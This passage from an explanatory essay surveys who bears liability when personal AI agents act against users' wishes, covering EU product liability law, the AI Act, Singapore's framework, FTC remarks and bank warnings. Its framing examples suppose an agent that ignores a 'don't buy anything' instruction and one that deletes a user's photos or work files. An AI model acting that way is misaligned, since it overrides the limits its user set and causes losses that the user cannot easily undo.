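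Both rules assume that a person made the payment, and it isn't settled how they apply when software makes it. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### European law

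The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some guides still give the original date of 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved it a day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter a great deal for agents, because developers update them often.

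People will mostly depend on national laws to use the directive against companies, and many countries were late in passing them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and can't use its terms of service to avoid liability to the person harmed. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, which should help people who have no way to examine a model.

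However, the directive leaves out some of the harms for which people most need limits on agents. It covers damage such as injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data that isn't for professional use, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help with the vacuum cleaner. A European whose agent deleted the family photos might have a claim if the agent was defective. A lecturer who lost course notes or a programmer who lost a live project probably would not, because their files were for work.

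The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their authority. For high-risk systems, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. This resembles the division described above. But the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone shopping for her home has no duties as a deployer, while a café owner who uses the same agent to order stock could be one. An ordinary shopping agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk. And the Act's division covers who must take precautions, not who refunds a purchase.

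The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Lawmakers disagree about whether to make one. A Green member quoted in Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which nobody would excuse as innovative. The comparison works well for an agent that ignores "don't buy anything" but less well for one that misjudges a vague request, because people expect a charger to do only one thing.

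### What officials and banks tell users

Singapore's framework for AI agents comes closer to addressing users' limits directly. The government launched this guidance for organisations in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it on 20 May. Its four parts cover assessing and bounding risks, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. At a minimum, organisations should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

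This would help users decide on limits, but telling users about their responsibilities doesn't ensure that agents follow those limits. The woman in the example could have read a full description of the agent, written the same sentence and still received the vacuum cleaner. The framework's technical controls would have to enforce the limits. Data-protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published material on agents, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

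Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that businesses can't avoid responsibility by blaming their AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). By that standard, a shop couldn't blame its sales agent for misleading a customer. But he was speaking about businesses that use agents, so his remark doesn't address whether a consumer or the developer should be responsible for a mistake by the consumer's agent.

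ActuIA reports that JPMorgan warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. By late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). Banks have already detected personal agents inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

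These warnings address the three jobs unevenly. They tell customers who will pay but give them no new way to enforce a limit. JPMorgan's block does enforce one, but the bank chose that limit, and the block also stops customers who want an agent only to read their balance. The bank says it supports secure data sharing through approved services, which may meet that need.

PYMNTS reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. The bank then can't tell whether the agent followed instructions, and the customer could lie about it. Any rule that makes payment depend on the user's limit therefore needs a trustworthy record of that limit. Kolt describes proposals for agents to carry identifiers and keep logs of their actions. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which covers how a personal agent identifies itself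 to a company and gets the customer's permission. To settle the vacuum cleaner case, such a standard would also have to pass on what the customer had forbidden. If the shop's software received "no purchases" along with the agent's identity, it could refuse the order, and a shop that accepted the order anyway could hardly claim it thought the agent had permission.
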